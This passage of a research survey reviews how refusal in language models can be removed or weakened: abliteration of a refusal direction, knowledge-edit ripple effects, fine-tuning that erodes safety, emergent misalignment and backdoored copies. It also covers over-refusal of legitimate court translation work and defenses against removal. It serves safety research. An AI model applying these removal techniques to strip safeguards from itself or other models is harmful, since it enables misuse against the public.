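GLM-5.3-Flash is less redundant than the toy model, in which editing two groups changes nothing. Editing attention and the dense group together lowered refusal in GLM-5.3-Flash by only 6.6 points, but editing the other two pairs lowered it by 29.5 and 54.1 points. Siu and colleagues' results also suggest that real models are less redundant than the toy, since one unedited module was not enough to maintain refusal in their models.

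The toy model fits the data better if requests differ in how far they exceed the threshold. Suppose the dense group contributes 1 unit, attention 2 and the experts 4. These values are invented to fit the results, and Shi and colleagues did not measure them. The last column of the table comes from a standard S-shaped curve, in which removing u units lowers refusal by 100 / (1 + e^(5.1 − 0.88u)) points.

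| Groups edited | Refusal rate (%) | Reduction (points) | Units removed | Reduction on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Dense | 93.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Attention | 91.0 | 3.9 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Attention and dense | 88.3 | 6.6 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Experts | 80.1 | 14.8 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Dense and experts | 65.4 | 29.5 | 5 | 33.2 |
| Attention and experts | 40.8 | 54.1 | 6 | 54.5 |
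| All three | 17.3 | 77.6 | 7 | 74.3 |

The curve comes within 4 points of every result. Removing the first units has little effect because most requests are well above the threshold, but later removals matter more because many requests are then close to it. So a single shared signal made of additive contributions can produce a large joint effect without any group changing in response to the removal of another. The fit is not strong evidence that the model works this way, since the curve uses four adjustable numbers to match seven results. In reality, the groups also influence one another, because later layers take the output of earlier ones as input.

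Shi and colleagues describe the joint effect as a property of the intervention. A standard method for dividing such an effect, which averages over the orders in which the groups could be edited, assigns 54% to the experts, 32% to attention and 14% to the dense group. They treat these shares as a way to allocate the total, and do not take either the shares or the joint effect to show where the model represents refusal.

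A shared signal along r cannot easily explain the refusals that survive the edit. If refusal depended only on the component along r, removing it from every writer would end all refusals, however strong the signal had been. After the edit, GLM-5.3-Flash still refused 62% of requests about violence on one benchmark, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, compared with 15% for illegal goods and services. These percentages are rough because each category had only 22 to 27 prompts. Incomplete removal does not explain the remaining refusals. When Shi and colleagues removed r from the writers' outputs at run time, at most 0.05% of it remained in the residual stream, and the model still refused 32% of the prompts on that benchmark.

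The direction might also have been wrong for these categories, since it was derived from harmful prompts in a different dataset. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting new sets of 1 to 12 directions to violent, sexual and hateful requests. The original refusal rate on 73 such requests was 98.6%. Every set lowered it, but only to between 20% and 47%. Adding directions did not steadily lower the rate further, which was 23% with three directions but 47% with five. The larger sets also caused more answers to run out of space before reaching a conclusion, which lowers the measured refusal rate even though the model might not have complied.

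This residue rules out the simplest version of the account, in which all refusal passes through one direction, but it does not show what produces the remaining refusals. Recognition of particular harms may affect the answer by a route that bypasses r, which would fit the category-specific harmfulness directions that Zhao and colleagues found. Some of the remaining refusals may also not come from safety training, since models with only pretraining already refuse some harmful requests. Some are also unlike standard refusals. On the same benchmark, a language model judge classified 38% of the edited model's answers as refusals, while a search for standard opening phrases found 27%.

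Subtraction finds only directions along which average internal states differ, so it could have missed a direction that controls the remaining refusals. Training a direction specifically on those refusals, as Wollschläger and colleagues did for refusal in general, would be a stronger test. If removing such a direction stopped these refusals, the model would have a second shared signal, written by its own set of weights. If no direction worked, that would suggest that these refusals have no common signal.

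## Side effects that spread too little or too far

Directional ablation left GLM-5.3-Flash with some of its refusals, so an edit can do less than intended even when it changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Edits can also change behavior they were meant to leave alone. Both problems are easiest to study in edits to facts, because anyone can work out which other facts should change along with the edited one and which should not.

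### A new sibling for Prince

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) describes RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests each edit with six kinds of question. In the paper's example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, because siblings are siblings of each other |
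| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
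| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The benchmark contains 2,000 facts newly added to the public database Wikidata, plus invented changes to 1,000 facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could produce correctly before the edit. Wrong answers therefore can't be due to a failed edit or to facts the model lacked.

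Three editing methods (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) averaged only 38% to 66% across the tests, depending on the model and the set of facts. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting but were much less reliable on logical generalization. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has many more related facts to update.

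The edits also broke facts that should have stayed the same. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.6% for relation specificity, which tests other facts about the edited subject. The model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, so the edit broke about three in five of the facts tested. ROME's specificity was much higher on CounterFact, at 75.4%, but the neighboring prompts there concern other subjects. RippleEdits' stricter scoring may explain part of the gap. But ROME's key represents the subject, so a question about Prince's mother can produce nearly the same key as one about his siblings, and the edited matrix then returns nearly the same altered value.

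Cohen and colleagues also read 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The model still gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text, or avoided the question with a word such as "unknown".

The models could often draw the right conclusion when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact before each question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA, so weak reasoning does not fully explain the failures after a weight edit.

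Newer models have both problems too. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to insert false facts into the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model. The edited model gave the inserted answer 99.1% of the time, but scored only 58.4% on questions that depend on the new fact and 41.7% for locality. An older method, Knowledge Neurons, had a locality of 95.8% but hardly changed the model. Its edit success was 21.1%, compared with 22.0% for the unedited model.

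### Why some consequences follow and others don't

Whether a consequence follows seems to depend on how much the two facts rely on the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, estimated this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability lists, for each weight, how fast that probability rises as the weight increases. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients for two answers:

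GradSim = cos(∇P(answer 1 | question 1), ∇P(answer 2 | question 2))

Suppose a model has two weights, and three answers have gradients (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). Moving the weights by (0.03, 0.04), along the first gradient, raises the probability of the first answer by about 0.03 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25. It raises the probability of the second by about 0.24 and leaves the third unchanged. GradSim is 0.96 between the first and second answers and 0 between the first and third. This calculation does not depend on whether one answer implies another.

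Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT and compared GradSim with success on the RippleEdits questions whose answers should change. The correlation reached 0.85, but the results fall into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. Two distant clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either.

Cases where logic and similarity disagree are better evidence. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues generally attribute their failures to low GradSim, but here they measured very high similarity between the statement and its negation, so an edit that promotes "Syria" for one promotes it for the other. Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models tend to output "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the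 wrong answer has the higher GradSim with the edit. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other, and GradSim was near zero even though both sentences state the same fact.

GradSim did less well on facts that should stay the same, where it had no significant correlation with how much their probabilities changed. If edits spread along shared gradients, the facts with the highest GradSim should have changed most, whether or not they were meant to.

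*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer pattern for those facts, found by comparing keys. The study tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed with the edit and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit disturbed the most (71.2%), despite its built-in protection. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, updated the most (68.2%) and disturbed the fewest (54.5%), so an editor can update more of the right facts without disturbing more of the wrong ones.

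Facts meant to stay suffered more when their keys lay close to the edited key, and more again when many of them lay close together. Facts meant to change did best when their keys were moderately close. Very close keys could hurt, and the reason is that an edited matrix W' treats similar keys similarly:

W'k₁ − W'k₂ = W'(k₁ − k₂)

If two keys differ by 0.1 and W' stretches no vector more than fivefold, the two values can differ by at most 0.5. This limit helps when both facts need similar values, but not when one question needs "Syria" and the other needs "Arabic". Huang and colleagues prove a version of it for whole groups of facts and use it to plan edits that do better in both cases.

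Both explanations rest on correlations. Neither group changed how similarly a model represents two facts and then repeated the edit.

### Harmless edits and unsafe answers

Enough edits to facts unrelated to safety, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, can make a model less safe. In their work on *SAME*, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make ordinary CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, one after another. The model gave unsafe answers to 12.3% of malicious questions both before editing and after 500 edits. The rate then rose to 14.0% after 1,000 edits, 16.7% after 1,500 and 21.0% after 2,000, before falling to 17.9% after 2,500.

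The results depend a good deal on the editing method. After 2,500 edits, MEMIT had reached only 14.9%, and a third method, NSE, 16.4%. AlphaEdit may do worse because it protects only keys like those from Wikipedia text, which contains few harmful requests, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A simpler possibility is that thousands of edits damage the model generally, and safety declines along with its other abilities. Over the first 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit's specificity fell from 66.1% to 60.6% and its generalization from 93.2% to 86.9%. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most editing methods preserved a model's general abilities for only a few dozen edits, and that different abilities declined at about the same rate. Safety scores also fell after dozens of edits. After 10,000 edits, the tested models produced empty or random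 output.

Damage can also make a model look safer, because a model that can't write coherently can't give a useful harmful answer. Li and colleagues saw some safety scores improve at 100 edits and suspected this was the reason. The fall in Llama 3's unsafe answers between 2,000 and 2,500 edits may have the same cause.

The problem is easier to see when some of the edits are harmful. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 edits and varied the share that paired a malicious question with an agreeable answer, such as "Are you a racist?" with "Yes". The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, which gave unsafe answers 9.7% of the time before any edits. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

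| Share of harmful edits | AlphaEdit: unsafe answers | AlphaEdit: MMLU | MEMIT: unsafe answers | MEMIT: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 47 | 8.7 | 64 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 44 | 10.9 | 66 |
| 10 | 45.3 | 49 | 14.3 | 67 |
| 20 | 53.6 | 41 | 21.6 | 67 |
| 50 | 31.0 | 35 | 25.0 | 64 |

The large rise to 53.6% occurred in a model that AlphaEdit had badly damaged. Harmless edits alone lowered its MMLU score to 47%, but unsafe answers stayed at 9.6%. So damage by itself did not make the model unsafe, though a damaged model may be easier to corrupt. When half the edits were harmful, MMLU fell to 35% and unsafe answers dropped, which Wang and colleagues attribute to vague replies.

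MEMIT's smaller increase is more convincing because general knowledge held steady while unsafe answers nearly tripled. With AlphaEdit, only 50 harmful edits among 1,000 raised Llama 3's unsafe answers from 14.0% to 45.0%, while its MMLU score fell only from 57% to 54%. Malicious questions resemble one another, so an edit that makes "Yes" or "Sure" more likely after one could easily do the same after the rest, even though agreeing with one doesn't entail agreeing with the others.

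*SAME* also introduces an editing method that steers changes away from the directions a model uses when it handles malicious questions safely. After 2,000 harmless edits to Llama 3, the model's rate of unsafe answers was 12.6% with this method and 21.0% with AlphaEdit, and the edits worked equally often. This suggests that the factual edits had been interfering with those directions. But the new method also had better specificity, so some of its advantage may come from doing less damage overall.

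### One biased sentence

A single edit can also have broad effects, and in this case general damage is a much weaker explanation. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted stereotyped sentences, such as "Poor performer in math is female", one at a time into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then tested it on short scenarios from BBQ, a social bias benchmark. In one, a woman and a man arrive late for a meeting, and the model is asked the secretary's gender. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

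When Chen and colleagues used ROME to insert a sentence about gender, the model gave more biased answers about gender and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. They averaged the results over five sentences for each type of bias. Fine-tuning had similar effects, while putting the sentence in the prompt had a much smaller effect. The model's general abilities barely changed. With ROME, accuracy went from 62.4% to 62.0% on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 85.0% to 85.4% on a test of logical relations between sentences.

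It is less certain that the edit spread prejudice. The bias score counts any answer that names a person or group as biased, even one that goes against the stereotype. Because the edit replaces "unknown" with "female", the model may have learned to pick someone whenever it sees this kind of question. That would raise the scores for race and religion without changing how the model represents either. Counting stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers separately would distinguish these explanations. In either case, the edit affected questions that have something in common with its target but whose answers do not follow from it.

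### What changes when the refusal direction goes

Directional ablation removes the refusal direction r on every input, so it likely has some effect on ordinary requests. People who publish models modified this way call the process abliteration and often present it as removing only refusals.

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested that claim on a task unrelated to refusal. Two original models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, and an abliterated version of each predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall. Each prediction included a confidence level, a time horizon and a short self-critique. The four models each made five predictions per stock in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. They all received the same prompt and evidence, and none ever refused.

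| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-critique | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-critique | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Both models became more optimistic, and general damage does not look like the reason. Every answer had the required format, and the two versions of Qwen3 scored identically on nearly every instruction-following check. The optimism did not reflect better forecasting either, since none of the models beat the market.

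There is mixed evidence that removing refusal makes a model bolder, as it might if refusal were a form of caution. Words of doubt became less common, but Qwen's stated confidence rose while Gemma's fell slightly, and repeated predictions agreed with one another about as often as before. If r carries something besides refusal, it apparently differs between the two models.

The effect on optimism may not be specific to r, either. Fafuła tested one abliterated model per family, both from the same publisher, and did not compare them with models that had a random direction removed. Any change of that size might shift a prediction that is close to 50/50. Small technical differences can also affect the results. Fafuła discarded a first run of the abliterated Gemma because its outdated template garbled the prompt, and a headline result from an earlier pilot disappeared once both versions ran at the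 same numerical precision.

Some edits are meant to remove refusals, and their side effect is that they remove too many. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarize criminal rulings, but some models refuse when the text describes violence or sexual abuse. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) turned 100 passages from public rulings into 5,200 requests in four languages. Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.8% of them before abliteration and none afterward. Content warnings fell only from 7.9% to 5.1% of answers, so they must depend partly on something that abliteration doesn't remove.

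The model translated almost as well as before. Its MMLU score fell by 0.7 points, and two other tests of general ability moved by half a point or less. But attacks from HarmBench, a set of genuinely harmful requests, now succeeded 55.5% of the time, up from 14.5%. They succeeded 82.5% of the time on a publicly available abliterated version of the same model. Requests to summarize a court ruling about abuse and requests for help committing abuse apparently trigger the same refusal signal in the model, as Zhao and colleagues' work on harmfulness directions would suggest, so removing that signal weakens refusal of both.

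The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points to 64.4%. These questions don't ask for harmful help, so the drop is closer to what Fafuła found. Contradicting a false belief and declining a request may share part of a direction, since both go against what the user seems to expect. This remains a guess because there was no comparison with a random direction.

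### Narrow training that spreads

The side effects of fine-tuning can spread even further. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained chat models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious or disturbing answers to unrelated messages, even ordinary ones like "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The narrow training data had a broad effect, although the training used many examples and changed many weights, so it wasn't a localized edit.

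In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines how far emergent misalignment spreads. They fine-tuned 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models on bad answers from one field at a time, such as risky financial advice. They found that fine-tuning shifted the models' internal states in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more similar for test prompts whose internal states had overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning.

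This resembles the result for keys and facts, with the advantage that the overlap existed before the change. The models' original states also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well-behaved their answers to different questions would be after fine-tuning. But the similarity measure includes the average shift, so it would be high even if fine-tuning had moved every prompt the same way. A shift at the prompt also doesn't show what caused the bad answer.

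A model could in principle learn only to give bad financial advice. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules, but none produced a model that learned the financial data equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. They cite a possible reason from Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one, and that the general solution is more stable.

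Other papers from 2026 give different explanations of what the training changes. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues attribute the spread to similarity between the training data and a harmful direction inside the model, whereas Orgad and colleagues think that fine-tuning releases harmful abilities that earlier training had compressed, so that the model loses safety training more than it learns anything new. One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments gives this second explanation some support. They trained models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, and even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from narrow training of any kind, much as AlphaEdit's harmless edits made Llama 3 less safe.

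### One principle for all of it

Together, these results suggest that an edit spreads to whatever shares internal representations with its target, whether or not the change follows logically. Negation and translation provide the best evidence, because in those cases logic and shared representation predict different results. The edit to DiCaprio's citizenship affected a sentence that contradicts it but not a sentence in another language that means the same thing. Aliases are weaker evidence because a model has usually learned that Prince and Prince Roger Nelson are the same person, so both logic and shared representation predict that the edit will carry over.

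For refusals, the principle implies that an edit meant to make a model comply with one request will also affect requests that the model represents similarly. These may differ from the requests a person would consider equally harmful.

The principle is easier to apply after the fact than to use for prediction. "Shared representation" means similar gradients in Qin and colleagues' work, nearby keys in Huang and colleagues', a direction in the residual stream in abliteration, and overlapping states at the prompt in emergent misalignment. Two inputs can be close on one of these measures and far apart on another, so almost any side effect will fit at least one. The principle also did not predict that confidence would fall in Gemma and rise in Qwen, which would have required measuring beforehand how r relates to confidence in each model.

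Shared representations could also explain why harmless edits make models less safe, as an alternative to general damage. Damage should affect all abilities to a similar degree, whereas shared representations should make some edits much more harmful than others. To test this, researchers could calculate the GradSim between each planned factual edit and the model's refusals of harmful requests. They could then make 1,000 high-similarity edits in one copy of the model and 1,000 low-similarity edits in another, keeping the total change to the weights the same. If both copies became equally unsafe, damage would be the better explanation. If only the high-similarity copy became unsafe, developers could use GradSim to screen factual edits for their effect on refusals.

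## What the findings mean for attackers and defenders of open models

Anyone with a model's weights can try to remove its refusals, but the result depends heavily on the kind of edit. After an edit confined to one trigger, a model often starts refusing again later in its answer, as Llama-2-7B-chat and some other models did. A change to the shared refusal signal weakens refusal on almost every request. When Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B-chat in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), its refusal rate on 550 harmful questions fell from 100% to 20.7%.

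Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusal, even when the training data is harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training two chat models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from a harmless instruction dataset raised the success rate of harmful requests from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also cites earlier work in which as few as 10 examples compromised a model's safety.

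A model that overrides a small edit is not necessarily robust. The override shows that the edit was too narrow or that its effect faded too soon, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a broader change.

Localized edits still suit an attacker who wants to hide the change. A single harmful test question exposes a model without refusals, while a backdoored copy keeps refusing until the trigger appears. Refusal tests can't rule out such an edit, but anyone who downloads a copy can check for changes by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the file, with that of the developer's original.

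### Does pretraining pull a model back?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why models lose refusal so easily. It argues that models are elastic, meaning that further training makes them lose what they learned from a small dataset much faster than what they learned from a large one. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so a model altered after safety training should drift back toward its pretrained behavior.

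The argument treats a model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model learns from a pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ and a still smaller new set D₃. Ji and colleagues prove that as D₃ grows, the model compresses both older sets less well, and that the two losses are related roughly by

loss on D₂ ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × loss on D₁

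If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, the model loses what it learned from the alignment set about 1,000 times as fast as what it learned from pretraining, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull that stretches one spring by a centimeter stretches a spring 1,000 times as stiff by a thousandth of a centimeter.

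The proof assumes a particular probability distribution over possible responses. It also assumes that the model learned from all three sets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and usually leaves out the older data.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but ended up less safe than the others. Their safety fell steeply at first and then leveled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in versions of one small model that had seen more pretraining data. This suggests that developers may not be able to make refusal last by adding more safety training of the same kind.

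A second experiment is less convincing. In all 27 comparisons, moving a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning gave a lower training loss than moving it forward. But the two directions used different target answers, so the earlier answers may have been easier to predict. Some of the gaps were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

Bach and colleagues looked for the same pull toward the pretrained model in individual training examples. They trained only on the examples with the largest gradients, which call for the largest weight changes. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B reached 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples with mid-sized gradients. The model's predictions were also closer to the pretrained model's, with a KL divergence of 0.14 instead of 0.18. This fits elasticity, but it is a correlation. The high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with short answers, unlike the wordy answers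 a chat model usually gives, so the model may have been unlearning its answering style, which weakened refusal as a side effect.

Elasticity, at least in its original form, doesn't predict that small edits will be overridden. A pull toward pretraining should make an edited model more compliant, since base models refuse much less than chat models. But in a fallback, the model returns to refusing, the behavior that safety training added.

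If safety training is treated as the large dataset and the edit as the small one, the theorem implies that refusal should prevail over the edit. This is consistent with an edited model returning to refusal at the tenth or twentieth token. But the theorem describes how further training changes the weights, and an edited model's weights stay fixed while it writes an answer. The return to refusal therefore needs another explanation, such as the model recomputing refusal at each token.

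It could still be true, in a looser sense, that more training makes a behavior harder to edit. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's edits to facts about popular subjects in GPT-J carried over less often to logically related facts. Popular subjects presumably appear more often in pretraining, but the number of related facts may explain the result equally well. A direct test would train copies of one base model on different numbers of refusals, apply the same localized edit to each, and count how often the refusal returned.

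### Are newer models harder to edit?

If developers were making refusal more robust, removing it should work less well on recent models. The developer of a newer removal method has claimed that this is true of methods based on a refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested the claim on five pairs of models, each made up of an older release and one from the same family that came out 9 to 23 months later. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion weights each, and those in the fifth were smaller.

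Young edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with one that optimizes the weight changes without estimating a direction. All edits had the same nominal search budget and the same limit on how far they could shift the model's predictions on harmless prompts. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 held-out harmful prompts. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number after an edit means the newer model still refused more often.

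| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based removal (average) | After optimization-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Young found no uniform trend. In both Qwen pairs, the increase in refusal from the older to the newer model after direction-based removal is close to the gap before editing, so it reflects a higher starting point more than resistance to removal. In Mistral Small, the newer model began with far more refusal than the older one and ended with about the same amount, so the edits removed more from it. OLMo was the only pair that started level and ended far apart after direction-based removal. The two Gemma models also started level, but optimization-based removal separated them and left the newer one with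 less refusal.

The results also depend heavily on chance, because the search for an edit is partly random. When Young repeated the small pair's ten edits with a different random seed, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The small pair's 14.2-point increase after optimization-based removal disappeared in the second run.

From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for one edit. The difference between two edits has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so a gap for a single method has to exceed about 26 points to stand out from the noise. For an average of three methods, the threshold is about 15 points. Young made each edit of the larger models only once, and so had to assume that their results vary as much as the smaller models' do. Under both noise models Young tried, only the direction-based increase in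 OLMo stood out among the differences in the last two columns.

The results also depended on the choice of prompts. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model kept slightly more refusal overall than the older one. This increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, on which the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal. On the other 772 prompts, it kept 6.8 points less.

Even the newer OLMo model isn't robust. Optimization-based removal left it refusing 10.8% of the prompts, and a modified copy that someone else had already published refused only 0.7%. A more determined attacker could therefore push refusal below the rates Young reports.

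*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers a possible reason why OLMo resists direction-based removal. The paper studies a 1-billion-weight model from the older OLMo generation. When the sample refusals in training all open the same way, the resulting changes to the model's internal states concentrate in a few directions. Varied openings can spread the changes out and make refusal harder to remove. Labunets measures this spread by stable rank, which is the total squared size of the changes divided by the squared size along their strongest direction. Two directions with squared sizes of 9 and 1 give a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1, while two with squared sizes of 5 and 5 give a stable rank of 2. Nobody has measured whether the newer OLMo model has a higher stable rank than its predecessor.

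### What defenses try to change

Some defenses teach a model to refuse without its refusal direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, removed this direction from models' internal states while training them to refuse harmful requests. With the direction removed, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests before this training and 10.4% after it. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma-7B.

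Training on the same refusals with the direction left in place brought the three rates only to 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, so most of the benefit in Llama and Mistral came from training with the direction removed. In sample answers, when Yu and colleagues removed the direction from the trained Llama model, it still opened playfully and then declined, much as edited models do when they fall back.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, went further with a method called DeepRefusal. They removed the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, so that the model had to rebuild its refusal from what remained. They also trained it to refuse after a harmful answer had already begun. They report that attack success fell by about 95% overall across four models and six kinds of attack. The drop was smaller when the attack was removing the refusal direction from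 Llama-2-7B, where the success rate fell from 90.4% to 36.9%.

The most informative result for the theory comes from training Llama-3-8B with only one of the two ingredients. The table gives attack success in percent.

| Training | Direction removed | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Refusing after harmful openings | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| Refusing with the direction removed at random | 0.0 | 83.7 |
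| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each ingredient protected almost only against the attack it targeted. How far into an answer a model can still refuse is evidently separate from how much its refusal depends on a single direction, so a developer who improves one can't count on improving the other.

The protection also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. A version of DeepRefusal that never removed the direction during training refused 20.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. This rate rose to 28.5% at the setting the researchers chose and to 49.5% when they always removed the direction.

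Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done, but the defense mostly failed. Removing the direction from that version of Llama 3 worked 75.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% in the earlier study. The training recipes differed in other ways, and so did the attacks. Yu and colleagues tested with much the same kind of removal they had trained against, while Xie and colleagues searched for the single most effective direction. A good score against one version of an attack may not carry over to another.

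Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that short, formulaic refusals produce a concentrated signal that is easy to find and remove. They therefore trained three models to answer harmful requests with a neutral description of the topic, then a refusal, then an ethical explanation. After the refusal direction was removed, these models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful questions, compared with 14% to 21% for the ordinary versions. The attack also damaged these models more than the ordinary ones. In Llama 2, the share of coherent answers fell to 89.1%, and accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test dropped from 46.4% to 41.8%.

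Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the signal over more dimensions. They found that removing the refusal direction brought the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts closer together by 38% in the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 13% in the retrained one. The same numbers could also arise because a model that begins with a neutral description may not represent refusal strongly until later in its answer. A direction calculated just before the answer starts would then miss the signal, and an attacker who looked at later tokens might succeed. Searching for a direction at the point where the refusal begins would help distinguish between these explanations.

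Other defenses leave refusal as it is and make its direction harder to find. Truong (2026), *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the signal inside the weights. This raised the refusal score after an attack by 14.70 points in Gemma-2-9B but by only 2.16 in Llama-3-8B. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) uses false directions to throw off the attacker's estimate. According to Young, it cut the success rate of one automated attack on a Llama 3 model from 88.7% to 18%. Such methods should offer much less protection against an attack that doesn't estimate a direction.

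Other defenses target fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves the internal structure of refusal while a model learns a new task. This helps a company that adapts a model in good faith, but an attacker can leave it out. Some defenses try to make the published weights themselves hard to retrain for harmful uses. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models protected in this way against two attacks that involve no fine-tuning, removing the refusal direction and supplying the start of a harmful answer. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test. In Young's summary of the work, an attacker who kept the best of many attempts at removal succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 99% when the model had no defense. These defenses assume that an attacker has to train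 the model on harmful material, but the model has already learned a good deal of it in pretraining.

Adversarial training, in which a model practices against attacks, doesn't always spread refusal out either. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a 7-billion-weight model trained against attack prompts that were updated as it learned. The best place to control refusal moved from a late layer to an early one, but the signal still occupied only a few dimensions. An attack fixed to the old layer might fail on such a model, and the model's developer could mistake that failure for robustness. Yu and colleagues' results for the same kind of training are consistent with this. The training cut the success rate of one type of attack prompt on Mistral-7B from 63.5% to 22.7%, but removing the refusal direction still worked 44.6% of the time.

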